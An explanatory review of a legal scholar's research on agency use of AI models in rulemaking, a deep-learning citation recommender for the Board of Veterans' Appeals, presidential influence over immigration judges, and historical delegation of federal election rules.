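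Courts usually defer to agencies on technical matters, but the note questions whether they should when a rule depends on an AI model. The FDA's expertise is in drugs, for example, and a computer scientist who comments on a rule may know more about the model than the agency does. But a rule that the agency can justify without the model raises no new problem. If software flags a risky kind of securities lending and the regulator's own records confirm the pattern, a court can review the rule like any other.

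In another of the note's examples, which is closer to Henderson and Krass's subject, the Social Security Administration adopts a model that approves the strongest disability claims and puts the weakest on a slow track. Although the agency designed the model carefully, over time it might go wrong in absurd ways, such as slowing down only claimants named Daniel. The note therefore favors duties that continue after adoption, such as annual reports on error rates and a right to challenge the agency's decision to keep using the model.

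Here the agency has chosen to make a formal rule. If it had installed the same model and called it guidance, there might have been no public proposal to comment on. That would be a loss, because the note suggests that people could use the comment stage to ask for regular reports on the model, and the agency would need a reasonable defense if it refused. But the note warns that commenters might end up debating computer science instead of the policy.

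Haim is more skeptical of outside checks in general. Courts review agencies only occasionally and tend to look for errors in individual cases, while an algorithm's faults affect thousands. Haim expects more from rules and oversight inside the agencies. Managers can probably fix problems that judges can't. But ICE's own management removed the release recommendation, and more internal control would not have helped the people ICE detained.

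## What has his research on agency courts and elections found?

Agencies that decide tens of thousands of cases a year struggle to keep their decisions accurate and consistent. Krass has worked on this problem with a machine learning tool for the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Whoever runs such an agency can also change thousands of outcomes at once, which he has studied using records from the immigration courts. His elections article is about history and constitutional law.

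### Predicting the next citation

The veterans' board decides more than 50,000 appeals a year. About 15% of its single-issue cases go on to a higher court, which reverses or sends back around 72% of them. In *Context-Aware Legal Citation Recommendation using Deep Learning* (2021), Huang, Low and colleagues tried to help the board's staff lawyers by predicting which case, statute or regulation they would cite next in a draft. Four co-authors, all at Carnegie Mellon University, built and tested the models, with Krass, Ho and Matthias Grabmair as mentors.

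The team used 324,309 board decisions, each about a single issue, and kept 10% for the final test. Lawyers write the same citation in many ways, and the training decisions contained about 97,000 different citation strings. Krass and Grabmair developed the software that matched these strings to standard entries. After the team dropped the rarest entries, 4,287 remained for the models to choose from.

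The simplest method always suggested the most common citations. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, found past decisions that cited the same authorities as the draft and suggested the other authorities those decisions cited. A text similarity method compared the 50 words before a citation with the words that had come before each authority in the past. The other two methods were neural networks, which received 256 tokens of the draft and tried to predict the first citation in the next 128. One was a BiLSTM, an older design trained from scratch, and the other was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT already trained on general English text.

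The team measured recall, the share of tests in which the model's list included the authority the lawyer actually cited next. For example, if a model makes suggestions for ten drafts, and the lawyer's citation comes first in six and in the top five in eight, recall is 60% for the top suggestion and 80% for the top five. A different authority counts as a miss, even if it would have served just as well.

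| Method | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common citations | 1.7% | 7.4% | 26.4% |
| Collaborative filtering | 10.2% | 25.5% | 45.4% |
| Text similarity | 16.4% | 41.1% | 66.2% |
| BiLSTM | 65.2% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa | 65.6% | 82.8% | 91.7% |

Lawyers usually paraphrase a rule just before they cite its source, and the neural networks were probably much better at recognizing the paraphrase. Some of the tests were also easy because the board reuses blocks of standard text that include citations. RoBERTa's earlier training on English text made almost no difference. Adding the year, the issue and the judge as inputs raised the text similarity method's top-five recall to 51.7%, but added less than one percentage point for either neural network.

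RoBERTa did much worse when the citation was further ahead. Its first suggestion was right 78.7% of the time when the citation came within the next 16 tokens, and 42.1% when it was at least 113 tokens ahead. It also failed on rare authorities. Of 2,037 authorities in one pass through the test data, only about 1,200 were ever its correct first choice. A new precedent is rare by definition, so the tool would be least useful for recent law, which a busy lawyer is most likely to have missed.

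Some of the errors were near misses. In a sample of 200, 16% of the wrong suggestions appeared a little later in the same passage. In another case, the lawyer had cited the regulation that defines "new and material evidence," and the model suggested the statute that tells the board to reopen a claim when a veteran has such evidence.

A more serious limitation is that the models learned from the citations the board's lawyers made, which may not be the right ones. If the lawyers habitually overlook a precedent, the tool will leave it out too. Huang and colleagues did not try the tool with the board's lawyers, so the study doesn't show whether it would reduce reversals. They suggested that later models might write citations themselves, as current language models do. One advantage of the 2021 method is that it can't invent a case, because it can only choose from authorities the board has already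 cited.

### How a president can influence immigration judges

Immigration judges decide whether the government may remove someone from the country. They work for the Justice Department, but regulations require them to use independent judgment, and the department may fire them only for cause. In *Executive Control of Agency Adjudication* (2022), Krass and his coauthors Hausman, Ho and Anne McDonough studied how much the first Trump administration influenced the judges anyway.

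The researchers assumed the administration mainly wanted more removal orders. Using the courts' case records, mostly from before the pandemic, they examined three ways to increase the number of orders: hiring more judges (capacity), hiring harsher judges (selection), and changing the law that every judge must apply (precedential rulemaking). They left out a fourth, quotas for how many cases each judge must finish, because they had no credible way to measure its effect.

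Hiring more judges worked. The administration cut the time it took to hire one from almost two years to about nine months, Congress paid for extra posts, and the number of judges rose from 289 to 466 in about three years. The courts had a backlog of more than a million cases by 2020, and most cases end in a removal order, so more judges meant more orders whatever the judges' politics. (Not every order leads to a deportation.)

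On average, a 10% increase in the number of judges in a quarter was associated with an 8.95% increase in removal orders. In fiscal year 2019, there were 465 judges and 205,471 orders. Adding one judge would have increased the number of judges by 0.215%, which implies 0.19% more orders, or about 395. Hausman and colleagues report 348 more orders, with a 95% confidence interval of 267 to 452, apparently because they rounded intermediate figures.

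This estimate comes from a correlation, though they treat it as causal. A government may hire judges because it expects more cases, but the researchers point out that this hiring began well before border crossings rose. Some of the extra orders would also have come a few years later anyway, when the cases reached the front of the queue.

Many Democrats supported the hiring too, partly because they hoped that judges with fewer cases would give each one more care. Hausman and colleagues doubt that hiring more judges helps immigrants overall. They think halving caseloads might cut the chance of removal by at most 5 percentage points. Even then, they calculate that doubling the number of judges would add nearly 100,000 more removal orders than it avoided. That calculation requires the new judges to be as busy as the old ones, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that caseloads halve.

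The selection of judges seems to have had little effect on removal rates. In cases where the immigrant was never detained, 73% of the judges appointed under Obama did have a lower removal rate than the median judge appointed under Trump, but the two groups often served in different courts and at different times, and some courts order far more removals than others. When the researchers compared cases from the same court that began in the same month, they found no statistically significant difference, and the margins of error were narrow enough to make even a 3-point gap unlikely.

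Political donations gave a similar result. The team found donation records for 48 judges appointed under Obama and 72 appointed under Trump, in a database that scores donors from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). The Obama appointees averaged −0.19 and the Trump appointees −0.42, so the Trump appointees were, if anything, slightly more liberal. However, about 70% of the judges had no match in the database, and former military lawyers, who tended to be more conservative, were especially hard to match.

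Hausman and colleagues suggest that career civil servants, who screen candidates first, hindered ideological hiring, but their evidence is weak. Under George W. Bush, political staff temporarily took over the hiring of immigration judges. The judges they chose were 3.1 percentage points more likely to order removal than other Bush appointees, but only 0.5 points more likely after adjustment for time and place. If bypassing career staff made so little difference, their presence may not have hindered ideological hiring much.

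The third method relies on the attorney general's unusual power to take over any case from the Board of Immigration Appeals and issue a decision that binds every immigration judge. Such a decision works much like a legislative rule, but without public comment, which Henderson and Krass discuss in their article on algorithms. Attorneys general used the power four times in eight years under Obama and 12 times in four years under Trump. The study covers three decisions that Jeff Sessions issued in 2018.

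In *Matter of A-B-*, Sessions declared that victims of domestic or gang violence would generally not qualify for asylum. After the decision, the success rate of Central American applicants fell suddenly. The rate did not change suddenly for Chinese applicants, who were much less likely to make these claims. The drop came mainly from judges who had been lenient before, and Obama and Trump appointees reacted similarly.

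The researchers fitted trend lines to the overall grant rate in the 180 days before and after the decision and found a drop of 6.7 percentage points between the lines at that date. They multiplied this drop by the number of asylum cases over a year to estimate about 5,200 extra removal orders, with an interval of 4,266 to 6,197. They counted every lost grant of asylum as a removal order, though some of these people may have won another form of protection.

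*Matter of A-B-* provides the study's best causal evidence. Gradual changes in politics or in the mix of cases can't easily explain a sudden drop in only one group, and the quotas for judges took effect several months later.

In *Matter of Castro-Tum*, Sessions abolished administrative closure, which had let judges put a case on hold indefinitely. Judges had been doing this in about 5% of cases, and they stopped almost at once. The researchers estimate that the change led to 2,868 to 5,914 extra removal orders in a year. This effect is much less certain, because nobody knows how the cases would otherwise have ended. The estimate assumes they would have stayed on hold, but the researchers concede that many would have resumed.

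Sessions meant the third decision, *Matter of L-A-B-R-*, to reduce adjournments, but he gave judges no clear test for refusing one, and the decision had no immediate effect. Hausman and colleagues conclude that judges change their behavior in response to clear rules but not vague standards. That is plausible, but it rests on only three decisions. Sessions hedged *Matter of A-B-* with the word "generally," so it was not a perfectly clear rule. Judges with crowded calendars also have practical reasons to adjourn, however firmly the attorney general words the instruction.

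Setting a precedent is very cheap compared with hiring an immigration judge. The researchers guess that a precedent takes 40 to 400 hours of legal work, while a new judge costs $0.8 million to $1.5 million a year. But a later attorney general can reverse a precedent, and a federal appeals court rejected *Castro-Tum* for its own region in 2019. Immigration judges, by contrast, stay for a median of 8.7 years.

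Krass's CV also lists two working papers but gives no results for either. *A Little Help For My Friends?*, which he is writing with L. Gailmard and Ho, is about Congress's influence over the veterans' board. He is writing *An Informational Approach to Voter Verification Policies* alone.

### Who may set the rules for federal elections?

The Constitution tells the "Legislature" of each state to set the times, places and manner of congressional elections. In 2020, many governors and election officials changed the rules because of the pandemic, often under powers that legislatures had given them. Supporters of the independent state legislature theory think "Legislature" means only the elected body, and that the state constitution cannot restrain that body when it regulates federal elections. Some also argued that the legislature may not give this power to anyone else. A federal appeals court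 relied on the theory in 2020 when it overturned Minnesota's extended deadline for mail-in ballots.

Krass tests the claim about delegation against the election laws of the thirteen original states between 1788 and 1839. He finds that local officials in nine of them had significant power over federal elections. New York's election inspectors chose the polling places and the hours. Virginia's sheriffs could move the polls if the usual town had a contagious disease, which is close to what officials did in 2020. When a disputed Virginia election reached Congress in 1794, one complaint was that a sheriff had extended the voting because of rain that never fell. A committee answered that the sheriff was "fully authorized to do so."

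Krass takes seriously the possibility that these officials were using an older right of communities to run their own affairs, rather than the legislature's power, especially in New England, where statutes often set no rule and the towns decided. But he argues that supporters of the theory can't accept this explanation. If local officials had their own power over federal elections, the legislature was not the only body that could regulate those elections, and the theory is wrong. If they had no power of their own, legislatures must have delegated it to them, and may do the same today.

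Krass's argument is neat, though some of the evidence is indirect. He counts a silent statute as a delegation only where historians have documented that local officials held the power, and several of his Massachusetts examples come from state elections. He doesn't claim that delegation is good policy, and some of the officials he describes used their power to help their political allies.

Krass expected the Supreme Court to adopt the theory, and counted five justices who had endorsed it. But the Court rejected its strongest form in *Moore v. Harper* (2023), as Gans, Gorod and Jessurun explain in *Moore v. Harper, Evasion, and the Ordinary Bounds of Judicial Review* (2024). This makes Krass's argument less urgent, because under the older precedents a state's constitution determines what its legislature may delegate. However, *Moore* was about whether state courts can review a legislature's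 election rules, not whether the legislature can delegate power to officials. Gans and colleagues also report that some commentators think the opinion leaves room for federal courts to supervise state election law. Anyone who challenged a governor's emergency order on that basis would still have to account for the example of the Virginia sheriffs.
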